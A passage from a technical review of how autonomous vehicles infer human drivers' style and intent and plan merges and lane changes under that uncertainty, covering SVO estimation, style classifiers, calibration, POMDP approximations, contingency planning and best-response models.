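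The procedure compares the average behaviour of recorded drivers with that of the model's drivers and adjusts the weights until the averages match. If recorded drivers travel at 27 metres per second on average and the model's drivers at 25, the procedure raises the weight on speed. If the model's drivers follow more closely than real ones, it makes the weight on closeness more negative.

Doubling every weight has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so we cannot tell from recordings alone whether a driver has strong preferences or chooses very consistently. Weights learned from many people at once describe a typical driver and may not fit any individual. Qiu and colleagues try to reduce this second problem by learning separate rewards for different styles. They used the rewards to predict the car behind in the target lane, then planned lane changes among cars that replayed recorded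 motion. The planner completed 86.8% of the lane changes when the predictions accounted for style, 83.8% when they did not, and 78.1% when they came from the IDM, so most of the improvement over the IDM did not depend on information about style.

### Estimating social value orientation during a merge

A vehicle can also learn general rewards in advance and estimate only one quantity specific to each driver while on the road. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) did this with social value orientation (SVO). It used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the rewards from recordings of traffic on Highway 101 in California, taken from the US government's NGSIM dataset.

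The software treats a merge as a game in which each driver chooses the best response to the others. It solves the game for each candidate social value orientation (SVO) to predict the driver's path. For example, it might predict that a prosocial driver would brake and an egoistic one would not. It then compares each predicted path with what the driver did and gives more weight to the SVOs whose paths came closer. It repeats this as the merge unfolds and uses the current estimate to predict what the driver will do next.

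The test covered 92 merges. The table gives the mean squared error in position relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No interaction between drivers | 1.000 |
| Game in which every driver is egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed SVO for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with a continually updated SVO | 0.753 |

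The paper's main reported gain of 25% is the difference between the first and last rows. Most of it comes from estimating SVO, since a game with purely selfish drivers cuts the error by only about 5%. Because the errors are squared, a 25% reduction corresponds to a drop of about 13% in the typical distance error. The improvement is real, but the 92 merges come from a single congested highway.

The estimates also changed a lot within a single merge. In one example, the driver behind the gap appeared egoistic two seconds in and refused to make room. At five seconds the driver dropped back and appeared more prosocial, then closed up again after the merge and appeared egoistic. A person's character doesn't change that quickly, so the updated SVO is better understood as a description of what the driver is doing at the moment, which belongs with intent more than with style. The better predictions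 in the last row are consistent with this, because the method gains from letting the angle change.

Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, a statistically significant difference. But the estimated angle partly reflects the driver's role, since a driver whose lane is ending has to push in and might look considerate a minute later on the main road.

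A vehicle could base its starting belief about a driver on psychological studies. Schwarting and colleagues cite findings that about 50% of people are prosocial and about 40% individualistic. Those figures come from experiments on how people divide rewards, so the vehicle would still need to check them against how often drivers in its city let others in.

### What style classifiers measure

Other systems label driving style directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information*, add written descriptions to the training data. They give the language model GPT-4o a table of speeds, accelerations and distances for a stretch of driving, and it writes a short account of what the driver did. A text encoder turns the account into numbers that help train a support vector machine classifier. Once trained, the classifier needs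 only sensor data, so the car doesn't have to run a language model. Qiu and colleagues combine a style label with a "cooperation score" between 0 and 1, and use both to decide whether a car should change lanes.

| Work | Recordings | What it predicts | Source of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, car-following | 628 stretches from 100 drivers in Changchun, China | Conservative, moderate or aggressive | Thresholds, then clustering, then four experts | 90.2% F1 |
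| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, lane changes | 633 lane changes from highD | Same three labels | Same procedure with other thresholds | 91.0% F1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 307 lane changes from NGSIM | Change lane or stay | What the recorded car did | 96.98% accuracy |

F1 is a score that falls when a classifier applies a label wrongly or misses cases that deserve it. Without the written descriptions, the same kind of classifier scored 83.8% on car-following and 84.4% on lane changes, so the descriptions help it reproduce the labels.

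The labels are less convincing as measures of style. In the car-following data, a stretch counts as aggressive if the car exceeds 120 kilometres per hour or if its time to collision with the car ahead, at current speeds, is under five seconds. The classifier's inputs are average speed, average acceleration and the same time to collision, so it is largely learning to reproduce rules based on its own inputs. The experts labelled only the stretches that the thresholds and clustering had left unclear.

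Traffic can also produce the same numbers. The average speed was 113 kilometres per hour in aggressive stretches and 81 in conservative ones. Someone who likes to drive fast but is stuck behind a lorry at 80 could easily be labelled conservative. Each label applies to only one stretch of road, so the same person can be labelled aggressive in one stretch and conservative in the next. A high score is therefore not evidence that the classifier has found a lasting trait of the driver.

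The 96.98% in the last row does not measure style recognition. Qiu and colleagues got their style labels by running k-means clustering on the average, spread and maximum of speed and acceleration, which would have produced three groups whatever the data. The cooperation score has no label of its own. Training adjusts it to help predict lane changes, and a penalty keeps it from straying too far from 0.5. Nobody checked it against whether the other driver cooperated.

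Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that the style label added little to the lane-change decision. Accuracy was 93.4% with neither a cooperation score nor a style label, 95.1% with the score alone, and 94.7% with both. These runs scored somewhat lower than the main reported result, so differences of less than a point are hard to interpret. The full system's accuracy also fell to 82.3% on the highD dataset without retraining. The original test may have been easy as well. The 307 lane changes were cut into 5,295 overlapping or neighbouring windows, and windows from the same lane change could appear in both the training and test data.

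A label can also rest on a formula that measures something simpler than its name suggests. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, estimate whether a driver will yield from four quantities: relative distance, relative speed, relative acceleration and SVO. They calculate SVO from how far the two cars move between one video frame and the next:

φ = arctan(distance moved by the merging car / distance moved by the other car)

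If both cars travel at the same speed, the angle is 45 degrees. If the merging car travels at 25 metres per second and the other at 20, the angle is 51 degrees, and the slower driver counts as more prosocial whatever the reason for their speed. The model also treats its four inputs as independent clues once the intent is known. Relative speed and this version of SVO contain nearly the same information, so the model may count the same slowdown twice. In the worked example above, this would raise the belief from 0.84 to 0.95.

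The training labels depend partly on who went first, which is a sound basis for judging intent. They also depend on the SVO score, which the model then receives as an input. The 2,196 training frames come from only 36 encounters, and frames from the same encounter are far from independent.

*StyleDrive* (2025), a collection of nearly 30,000 driving scenes, uses rules about motion and surroundings to label each scene aggressive, normal or conservative. On narrow roads and in merging zones, for example, it assigns "conservative" to a car that behaves cautiously around a pedestrian or a car ahead. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured how much the drivers' motion differed between the three groups. The labels accounted for 0.6% of the variation in peak acceleration, 1.2% in peak braking and 8.8% in average speed. Grouping the scenes by speed instead produced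 larger differences on nearly every measure of motion.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because labels that adjust for the scene should not correlate closely with raw acceleration across all scenes. Still, if speed explains more than the label, the label adds little for a planner. *DISC* (2025), a dataset of simulated crashes, also shows that a style's name can differ from the driver's motion. In a scene with an unexpected pedestrian, drivers with the "angry" and "high-velocity" styles had lower average acceleration than the rest, and some drivers' two leading styles were contradictory, such as "patient" and "risky".

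The surroundings can mislead even a system that recognises individual drivers. In the DriveDNA study described earlier, Wang, Li and Zhou found that programs using only forward video could recognise drivers about as well as programs using vehicle motion, but the video programs relied heavily on recognising the route. A convincing test of style has to follow the same person into different traffic or compare different people in the same traffic, and most of the labels above come from neither kind of comparison.

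### Several weighted futures

Modern trajectory predictors often use a neural network to produce several possible paths for each nearby car, each with a probability, without labeling the driver's style or intent. Engineers train the network to give a high probability to what cars in recorded traffic did next.

Such a network can use style without representing it explicitly. For example, assume that a driver who intends to yield opens a usable gap 90% of the time, and any other driver does so 10% of the time. If the estimated probability that a driver intends to yield is 0.84, the probability of a gap is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 77%. A Bayesian filter would calculate the 0.84 first and then this sum, while a neural network can learn to output 77% directly from the same few seconds of motion.

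The planner then depends on the predicted probabilities being right, and common accuracy scores don't fully test that. One popular score measures only the error of the predicted path closest to the true one and ignores its probability. Li and colleagues use the average distance between the true path and all the predicted paths, weighted by probability. This score includes the probabilities but can reward overconfidence. Suppose a car has a 60% chance of following path A and a 40% chance of following path B, and the paths are 20 metres apart. A predictor that correctly gives 60% and 40% has an expected error of 9.6 metres. A predictor that gives path A 100% has an expected error of only 8 metres, even though it rules out a path the car takes 40% of the time.

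Calibration tests whether predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Engineers collect all the cases in which the predictor gave roughly a 70% chance of yielding and count how often the driver yielded. If the rate is close to 70%, and the same holds for other probabilities, the predictor is well calibrated. One summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If 600 predictions of 80% come true 70% of the time, and 400 predictions of 30% come true 35% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. For paths, engineers either match each recorded path to the nearest predicted one before comparing frequencies, or check whether regions meant to contain a car 90% of the time do so. *Interpretable and Realtime Predictions of Social Interactions for Autonomous Vehicles* includes probability calibration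 among its tests of trajectory prediction.

A predictor needs to distinguish between drivers as well as be calibrated. If 60% of drivers yield, a predictor that always outputs 60% is perfectly calibrated but gives the planner no information about the particular driver in front of it. The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. In the example with two paths, the correct forecast scores 0.24 and the overconfident one 0.40.

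Averages can also hide errors about particular kinds of driver. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of yielding for a group of drivers, but half are timid and yield 90% of the time, while half are aggressive and yield 50% of the time. The prediction is right on average, but the vehicle will be too cautious with the timid drivers and too bold with the aggressive ones. Engineers can detect this only if they can sort the drivers independently of the prediction.

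### Why motion may not reveal the driver

Better software will not always solve these problems, because the observed motion is sometimes not enough to distinguish between a driver's possible internal states. If two states make the motion equally likely, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Statisticians call such states unidentifiable from the data.

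In the IDM, drivers with different preferences can slow down at the same rate. Suppose one driver prefers a 1.4-second gap and a speed of 120 kilometres per hour, while another prefers a 1.0-second gap and a speed of about 98. If each is travelling at 25 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car at the same speed, both slow down at 0.24 m/s², and no sensor could tell them apart by their acceleration. But if an autonomous vehicle merged 25 metres ahead of each driver at that speed, the first would brake at 2.1 m/s² and the second at only 1.2 m/s².

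In this case, a change of situation would reveal the difference between the two drivers. With 80 metres of clear road ahead, the first would accelerate at about 0.7 m/s² and the second at about 0.2 m/s². Whether a vehicle can identify a driver's style therefore depends on which situations it observes, and steady traffic is often the least informative. Attention is even harder to infer, because a distracted driver and a calm driver may both hold a constant speed until something unexpected happens.

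Encounters are also short. In the worked example, a vehicle that must be 99% confident before it pulls in has to observe four independent slowings in a row, which takes four seconds at one clue per second. Learning a person's style takes longer. In the DriveDNA tests, Wang, Li and Zhou gave their programs one to ten minutes of driving data from inside each person's car. The useful evidence also tends to come late. In a simulated merge by Schwarting and colleagues, the SVO estimate was vague until the vehicle neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other. The estimate then moved quickly to the true value and drifted away again after the merge.

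The vehicle's own driving also affects the evidence. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes merging as reciprocal, with each driver influencing and responding to the other, and argues that researchers still lack basic knowledge of how these exchanges unfold. If the vehicle cuts in sharply, nearly everyone brakes. Suppose the probability of slowing is 0.95 for a driver who meant to yield and 0.90 for one who didn't. Seeing the driver slow should raise the belief that they meant to yield from 0.60 to only 0.61. Software that still uses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 would raise it to 0.84, because it would treat braking to avoid a collision as strong evidence of an intent to yield.

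An autonomous vehicle that hangs back before merging learns almost nothing about whether a driver would yield. Drivers who would gladly make room have no reason to slow for a vehicle that shows no sign of merging, so they hold their speed just as unyielding drivers do. The vehicle can sometimes get better evidence by moving slightly to see how the driver reacts, which engineers call active probing. Without probing, a vehicle that wrongly expects a driver not to yield can bring about that outcome by hesitating. The driver sees the hesitation, decides to go first and closes the gap, and the software records another driver who does not yield.

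## Choosing an action when the driver's type is uncertain

A planner needs more than a belief about the other driver. It also needs to know what each possible mistake would cost.

Suppose the autonomous vehicle on the ramp can either wait for the driver on the highway to pass and merge behind, or merge ahead. Waiting carries a penalty of 10 for lost time, whatever the driver does. Merging ahead carries no penalty if the driver yields and a penalty of 100 if the driver does not. If b is the estimated probability that the driver will yield, the expected penalty for merging ahead is 100 × (1 − b). This is lower than the penalty for waiting only when b is above 0.9.

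In the earlier worked example, the planner starts with a belief of 0.6 that the driver is the type who yields. Merging ahead of such a driver carries no penalty, so a planner that acts on the most likely type merges. The expected penalty for merging is 0.4 × 100 = 40, four times the penalty for waiting. After the driver slows once, the belief rises to 0.84 and the expected penalty for merging falls to 16, so waiting is still better. Merging becomes the better choice only after the driver slows a second time, when the belief is about 0.95 and the expected penalty is about 5.

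The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a failed merge cost 1,000 instead of 100, the vehicle would need a belief of 0.99, or four slowings in a row. Small errors in the belief matter most near the threshold. For example, software that counts one slowing twice merges at an expected cost of 16, which it miscalculates as 5.

The vehicle can also delay its choice and watch the driver. After one more second, its belief becomes either 0.84 or 0.36. Waiting is the better option in both cases, so the extra second doesn't change the decision. Watching for two seconds can change it, because there is a 31% chance that the driver slows in both, and the vehicle then merges with an expected loss of about 5. Otherwise it waits, with a loss of 10. The average loss is 8.5, which is better than 10 if the two seconds of watching add no loss themselves.

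### Partially observable Markov decision processes

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this kind of problem so that software can weigh acting now against learning more. It has seven parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the merge |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states | Positions and speeds of both cars, and the driver's type |
| A | Actions | Speed up, hold speed, brake, move over |
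| T(s′ \| s, a) | Probability of each next state | How each type of driver responds to each action |
| R(s, a, s′) | Reward | Minus the costs of delay and of a failed merge |
| O | Possible observations | Positions and speeds, but not the type |
| Z(o \| s, a, s′) | Probability of each observation | Sensor accuracy |
| γ | Discount, from 0 to 1 | How much later rewards count |

If the vehicle could observe the type directly, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which is much easier to solve. Since it cannot, it needs a policy π that selects an action for every possible belief. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect from the current belief b:

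V(b) = E [ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(bₜ), sₜ₊₁) ]

The sum depends on the later beliefs bₜ, so an action that leads to a better-informed belief gets credit for the better choices that follow, as two seconds of watching did in the example.

With two driver types, the belief is a single number, and a short calculation by hand is enough to choose an action. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulations, each driver had eight hidden parameters and there could be ten vehicles on the road. Even POMDPs with a fixed number of steps are PSPACE-complete, which means an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist, so planners simplify the problem.

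### Ways to approximate the problem

The simplification that takes the least computation is to treat every driver as "normal", or as whichever type currently seems most likely, and solve an ordinary MDP. The resulting plan has no protection against the assumed type being wrong, which is why the vehicle in the example incurs an expected cost of 40.

A planner can instead treat style as random noise, as if each driver drew a new style from the population at every step. In the merge, it would give the driver a 60% chance of yielding in every second, even after the driver had slowed three times, so it would always wait and incur a penalty of 10. Such a planner is cautious and needs little computation, but it cannot use what it observes about a particular driver.

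A third method estimates the driver's parameters and plans as if the average of the estimates were correct. This works well when the estimates are close together, but when they fall into two groups, the average can describe a driver who fits neither, such as one who goes 60% of the way toward yielding.

QMDP keeps the whole belief for one step and then assumes that all uncertainty disappears. For each possible state it calculates the value of an action as if the vehicle could observe everything, and then averages over the belief:

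Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a)

The optimism in this formula can make the vehicle delay when it shouldn't. Suppose that each extra second of watching adds a penalty of 3 because it uses up ramp. QMDP assumes the vehicle will know the driver's type after that second, so it scores watching at 3 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 and selects it over waiting, which scores 10. But the belief after that second will be only 0.84 or 0.36, so the vehicle will have to wait anyway, for a total penalty of 13. QMDP then repeats the mistake, because at either belief it scores another second of watching below 10. It also never selects an action with a higher penalty in order to learn the driver's type, because it assumes the type will be revealed whatever the vehicle does.

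Tree search over beliefs avoids this assumption. The planner simulates many possible futures and stores them as a tree in which the vehicle's actions alternate with what it might observe next. Each simulation adds to the tree and updates the estimated value of the actions along its path. Using an "upper confidence" rule, the planner mostly simulates promising actions but occasionally tries others.

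Observations such as speed are continuous, so no two simulations would produce the same one, and the tree would become very wide and only one step deep. POMCPOW, the planner that Sunberg and Kochenderfer used, limits the width by allowing about 4.5 × N^0.1 different outcomes for an action it has tried N times. That is about seven after 100 tries and nine after 1,000. Each outcome has its own small set of weighted particles, which represents the belief the vehicle would have at that point. The search can therefore show that one second of watching would not be enough. This takes more computing time, because the simulations must cover future beliefs as well as future traffic.

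### Three lane changes on a simulated freeway

*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) measures how much an autonomous vehicle could gain from perfect knowledge of other drivers. In simulation, the vehicle started in the right-hand lane of a freeway with four lanes and had to reach the far left lane in as little time as it could. One planner knew every driver's parameters, and another treated every driver as normal. When both were allowed an average of 0.5 hard brakes per run, the first planner reached the leftmost lane 9 seconds sooner, in half the time. When both had to finish in an average of 10 seconds, the first planner caused 0.4 fewer hard brakes per run, also a reduction of half.

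When drivers' parameters were independent of each other, a realistic planner, a forerunner of POMCPOW, achieved about half of that gain. Planning for only the most likely set of parameters was barely better than assuming that every driver was normal.

The 2020 study by Sunberg and Kochenderfer made the task stricter by requiring the vehicle to complete its three lane changes within 1,000 metres. The other drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and the MOBIL lane-change rule, with parameters spread evenly between "timid" and "aggressive". Every 0.75 seconds the planner chose from up to ten actions. Nine combined speeding up, slowing down or holding speed with moving left, moving right or staying in lane. The tenth was to brake as hard as necessary to stay clear of the car in front.

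No car crashes in these simulations, because the driver models always brake in time and the software removes any action that would lead the autonomous vehicle into a collision. Sunberg and Kochenderfer instead counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or travelled slower than 15 m/s. They argue that a real vehicle would have a separate system for preventing crashes, and they say they found no suitable model of how people behave just before one. This choice makes the results less informative about danger, because a planner that misjudges a simulated driver causes a hard brake at worst, while a real driver who is looking at a phone might not brake at all.

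The planner earned a reward of 1 for reaching the lane in time and lost λ for unsafe events. The weight λ works like the costs in the merge example. Ignoring the discount, a planner with λ = 8 should accept at most a one-in-eight risk of causing a hard brake to reach the lane, while a planner with λ = 0.5 should reach the lane even if that is certain to cause one. Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran each planner at five values of λ, with 5,000 simulated drives for each, and plotted the share of successful drives against the share of safe ones. They joined the five points for each planner into a curve. A planner is better if its curve shows more success at the same level of safety.

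The planner that assumed drivers were normal was overconfident. It usually reached the lane, but with many unsafe events. The planner that treated style as noise was safe but never succeeded in more than 80% of drives. Planning for the average estimate usually did better than both, though it was still overconfident. QMDP did better still, and POMCPOW matched or beat it. Compared with the first two planners, which learned nothing about individual drivers, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe events or raised the success rate by 50%.

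For two planners, raising λ, the weight on safety, made drives less safe at one point on the curve. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this to the more cautious plan keeping the vehicle on the road longer, which left more time for events that its inaccurate driver model could not predict. The number of hard brakes per kilometre still fell.

### Correlated traits and wrong driver models

POMCPOW's advantage depended on how strongly drivers' parameters were correlated. When a single "aggressiveness" number determined all of a driver's parameters, the vehicle could learn most of what it needed from speed alone. Preferred speed is easy to estimate because freeway drivers spend most of their time near it. QMDP, POMCPOW and planning for the average estimate all came close to a planner with perfect knowledge. When the parameters were independent, the vehicle could not tell from speed how a driver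 would react to a car cutting in. POMCPOW then clearly beat QMDP, which clearly beat planning for the average, and all three fell well short of the planner with perfect knowledge. Results for a correlation of 0.75 lay between these extremes.

Real drivers may be closer to the harder case. In the Swedish motorway study described earlier, drivers' following habits were only weakly related to their speed and lane changes. That study did not fit the same parameters, so the comparison is rough, but its findings give little support for planners that rely on a single aggressiveness score.

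Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested planners whose assumptions about drivers were wrong. Errors about the range of driving styles mattered more than errors about correlation, which did little harm. For example, the planner always assumed preferred time gaps between 1 and 2 seconds, while the simulated drivers' gaps might range from 0.5 to 2.5. Performance fell substantially when drivers varied more than the planner assumed, but only slightly when they varied less. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore recommend starting with a wide range, because a filter that begins with no guess near 0.5 seconds has trouble identifying a driver who follows that closely.

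This is a mild form of model misspecification, because the simulated drivers and the planner's model of them both used the IDM and MOBIL, and only the planner's parameter values were wrong. A real driver may follow neither model. The IDM also leaves out yielding, so the study tests how drivers react when a car cuts in front of them, but not whether they open a gap beforehand. The simulated drivers' intentions also don't change. Sunberg and Kochenderfer name the driver model as the main weakness of their work.

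### One first move, several plans

Contingency planning prepares one plan for each type of driver instead of planning over the full tree of beliefs, and it requires all the plans to begin the same way. On the ramp, the vehicle might spend the first second matching the driver's speed next to the gap. It then accelerates into the gap under one plan, or brakes and merges behind the driver under the other. The shared beginning keeps both plans possible, so the vehicle can start before choosing between them.

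Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, write this as a single optimisation problem:

minimise Σ πₛ Jₛ, with u(k, i) = u(k, j) for every step k up to k_b

Each future s has a probability πₛ and a plan with cost Jₛ. All plans must use the same controls u (steering and changes in acceleration) until the branching time k_b. Each plan must also avoid collisions in its own future, so the shared beginning must be safe whichever future occurs, however unlikely. A planner that only minimises average cost could accept a small risk of collision.

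Bouzidi and colleagues tested this in 100 randomly generated merges with three other cars, which followed the IDM with random parameters. A neural network supplied six possible paths for each car.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely path only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 36 ms |
| One plan that suits four predictions | 87% | 13% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Four branches, one per prediction | 92% | 7% | 1% | 233 ms |
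| Two branches, similar futures combined | 96% | 4% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Three branches, similar futures combined | 96% | 4% | 0% | 99 ms |

The first row shows the planner that acts on its best guess. The second planner is safe but abandons the most merges, because it requires one path that works in every possible future and doesn't account for information the vehicle will soon gain. Branching allows the vehicle to complete most of those abandoned merges. With 100 runs, the differences between 92% and 96% could be chance, and a planner with zero collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

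The fourth planner is faster than the third because it combines predictions that leave the vehicle nearly the same room to drive. If a car might pass at 24 or at 25 metres per second, one plan can usually handle both. Each plan uses only the space that is free in every prediction in its group, so it still covers the unlikely ones.

The branching time is the hardest setting to choose. If it is too early, the vehicle commits before it has enough evidence, but if it is too late, one of the options may no longer be available. In one simulated intersection, the software estimated that it needed 1.7 seconds to be sure enough of what the other road users would do, but it could keep both of its plans open for only 0.9 seconds, so it replaced the faster plan with a more cautious one that let it delay the decision longer.

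The method also shares some of QMDP's optimism. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that the vehicle fully knows the other driver's decision once the plans separate. In the worked example, a plan that branches after one second would treat a belief of 0.84 as certainty. The vehicle keeps replanning, so it need not act on that certainty, but the assumption may already have led it to choose a worse first move.

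Each additional road user can multiply the number of possible futures, so five drivers who each may or may not yield produce 32 combinations. Some situations can be covered with fewer branches. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) plans for a car approaching pedestrians who may step into the road, and uses five branches for four pedestrians instead of 16. The car brakes less in advance when pedestrians are unlikely to cross, but the planner always includes a plan to stop in front of any pedestrian whose intention is unclear. A review, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), concludes that such planners are still difficult to run in real time in dense traffic where some road users are hidden from view.

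*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that makes two plans sharing their first 0.4 seconds. One follows the predicted motion of the other cars, and the other stays clear of everywhere those cars could go, given how hard they have accelerated and braked so far. In 33 simulated runs of one highway cut-in, this planner had no collisions. A version that relied on a single prediction collided in 27% of runs, and an older planner that assumed constant speeds collided in 18%. A worst-case version also avoided every collision, but it averaged 15.8 metres per second, compared with 19.3 for the two-plan version. The two-plan version came within 1.5 metres of another car, while the worst-case version stayed at least 6.5 metres away. The two-plan version took 34 milliseconds to compute a plan. This comparison was simulated, and tests on physical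 vehicles are rare.

The same planner then controlled a one-tenth-scale car that tried to overtake another at about 3 metres per second while the other car moved into its path. Cameras around the room measured both cars' positions. The test shows that the planner can run on moving hardware, but not that it would work with a real car's sensors or with a human driver.

A simpler planner, described in *Speed Optimization Algorithm based on Deterministic Markov Decision Process* (2025), has run on a full-size car. The car merged on a test course and adjusted to other vehicles as they sped up and slowed down. The planner finished each calculation within its 0.1-second planning step. It saves time by using a deterministic model, which leaves out uncertainty about what the other vehicles will do. The car also received the other vehicles' speed and acceleration from measuring equipment instead of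 its own sensors.

### Choosing among whole policies

Multipolicy decision-making also saves time by searching a short list of behaviours instead of all possible movements. Each behaviour is a complete policy, such as "keep the lane and slow down to yield", which specifies how the vehicle will respond as traffic changes. The software simulates and scores each policy against each type of driver, averages the scores, weighting each type by its current probability, and picks the policy with the best average.

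For the merge, the list might contain three policies: go ahead, wait, or watch for two seconds and merge only if the driver slows in both. Pairing each policy with a yielding and a non-yielding driver gives six combinations to simulate, each of which would need several runs if behaviour is random. At a belief of 0.6, the expected costs are 40, 10 and 8.5, so the vehicle would choose the third policy. The vehicle benefits from future observations without searching over beliefs, but only because an engineer included that policy, and simulation cannot find a good response that is missing from the list.

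*Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching* (2020) applies the approach to lane changes. The software uses simple rules to estimate the probability that each nearby driver will stay in lane, move left or move right, and it uses these probabilities as weights when comparing policies. In a test on data from a car's onboard sensors, the software chose to slow down when another vehicle overtook and merged aggressively. The test was open-loop, meaning the software's choices did not control the car, so it could not show how the other driver would have responded.

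*MARC* (2023) combines policy simulation with contingency planning. It simulates policies such as accelerating, stopping at a line or passing an obstacle within the lane. If a policy fails a safety check, the software replaces it with a fallback and simulates again. Contingency planning then provides the detailed movements, which the policies don't specify.

### What computing time buys

If a planner takes too long, the situation has changed by the time it chooses an action. Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of extra computation in a simulated ramp merge. The other driver yielded in half of the 600 runs. None of the planners caused a collision.

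| What the planner considers | Merged ahead | Computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Only the worst case | 1.0% | 0.047 s |
| Several futures, with a driver who does not react | 4.6% | 0.324 s |
| Several futures, with a driver who reacts | 24.6% | 0.431 s |
| The same, plus a bonus for informative actions | 47.3% | 0.434 s |
| The same, with the belief updated inside the plan | 43.0% | 1.148 s |

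A vehicle that went ahead only of drivers who yield could merge ahead at most 50% of the time. Adding more futures helped little while the planner assumed that the other driver would not react. Including the driver's reactions raised the share of merges ahead fivefold, which fits Trautman's account of the freezing robot. The last two planners also choose actions partly to find out how the driver will respond, which the next section covers. The planner that updates its belief inside the plan merged ahead slightly less often than the one with the bonus, but it drove more smoothly and had the lowest overall cost.

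None of the planners that consider several futures was fast enough for a real car. Each plan covered 0.75 seconds of driving, and the slowest planner took an average of 1.148 seconds to produce one. The vehicle would travel more than 10 metres in that time at 9 metres per second, its desired speed in one of the simulations. Part of the delay comes from the planners being written in Python and run on a laptop.

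*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much efficient software can help. Its planner accepts QMDP's assumption because this lets a processor work on separate futures at the same time. The planner compares nine manoeuvres across 64 sampled futures, up to eight seconds ahead. On 272 difficult scenes with reactive traffic from nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from recorded traffic, it scored 84.2 out of 100 and took 9 milliseconds per plan. Of two planners that search over beliefs, one scored 82.8 and took 259 milliseconds, and the other scored 83.1 and took 503. With a slightly longer time limit, and including the neural network that predicts other cars' paths, *Vec-QMDP* took 65 milliseconds in total on a server processor.

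The scores are not evidence that QMDP's assumption is harmless, because the QMDP planner was faster and examined far more futures than the others in the time available. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that QMDP cannot fully plan to gather information. Another limitation matters more on a ramp. In each sampled future, the other cars follow a fixed path whatever the autonomous vehicle does, so the planner can rely on a driver making room only if the predictor has already included a future in which the driver does.

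Planners that do model reactions are also getting faster. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method in the table that needs the most computation to several lanes and several other drivers, with a separate belief about each driver. At every step the planner has two yes-or-no variables for changing lanes and four for each nearby car, which specify whether to pass ahead of it, behind it or on either side. With three cars, that makes 14 variables per step. A neural network fixes the ones it can predict confidently, about 76% of them, and the planner solves for the rest. This made planning 2.5 times faster on average in simulation, with almost no loss in the quality of the plans. The model still leaves out how the other drivers react to each other.

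A vehicle can also use its slowest planner only when needed. Qi and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose between three of their planners based on the two cars' motion and the current belief. The network chose the slowest planner in only 1.4% of steps and the worst-case planner in 56.3%. The vehicle still merged ahead in 44.8% of runs, and the average computing time fell from 1.148 to 0.313 seconds. To reduce the risk of missing the few steps that need the slowest planner, they trained the network with a heavier penalty for choosing too simple a planner than for choosing one more elaborate than necessary.

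## Probing and influencing other drivers

An autonomous vehicle on a ramp can probe a highway driver by edging towards the driver's lane and watching the reaction. The same movement may also cause the driver to make room when they otherwise would not have. To plan for either effect, the software needs a model of how people respond to the vehicle.

### Best-response planning

A best-response model assumes that a human driver picks the action that is best for them given what the vehicle does. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, writes the driver's choice as

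u_H\*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

Here u_R is the vehicle's planned steering and acceleration over the next few seconds (R stands for robot), u_H is the driver's, and R_H is the driver's total reward over that time. The vehicle then chooses the plan that gives it the highest reward R_R once the driver's predicted reaction is included:

u_R\* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H\*(u_R))

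On the ramp, the planner simulates merging ahead of the driver, predicts that the driver will brake because they prefer braking to crashing, and scores the merge based on that prediction.

A more realistic model would treat the interaction as a game in which the driver also tries to influence the vehicle. Sadigh rejects this model because the game takes too long to solve and because people in everyday tasks tend not to behave as its solution predicts. Her model instead assumes that the driver can work out the vehicle's plan for the next few moments and adapts to it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this research, calls this a leader–follower game, with the vehicle as leader.

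To improve a plan step by step, the software has to know how much a small change in the vehicle's motion would change the driver's reaction. At the driver's best reaction, braking slightly more or less no longer raises their reward, so the slope of R_H is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

du_H\*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

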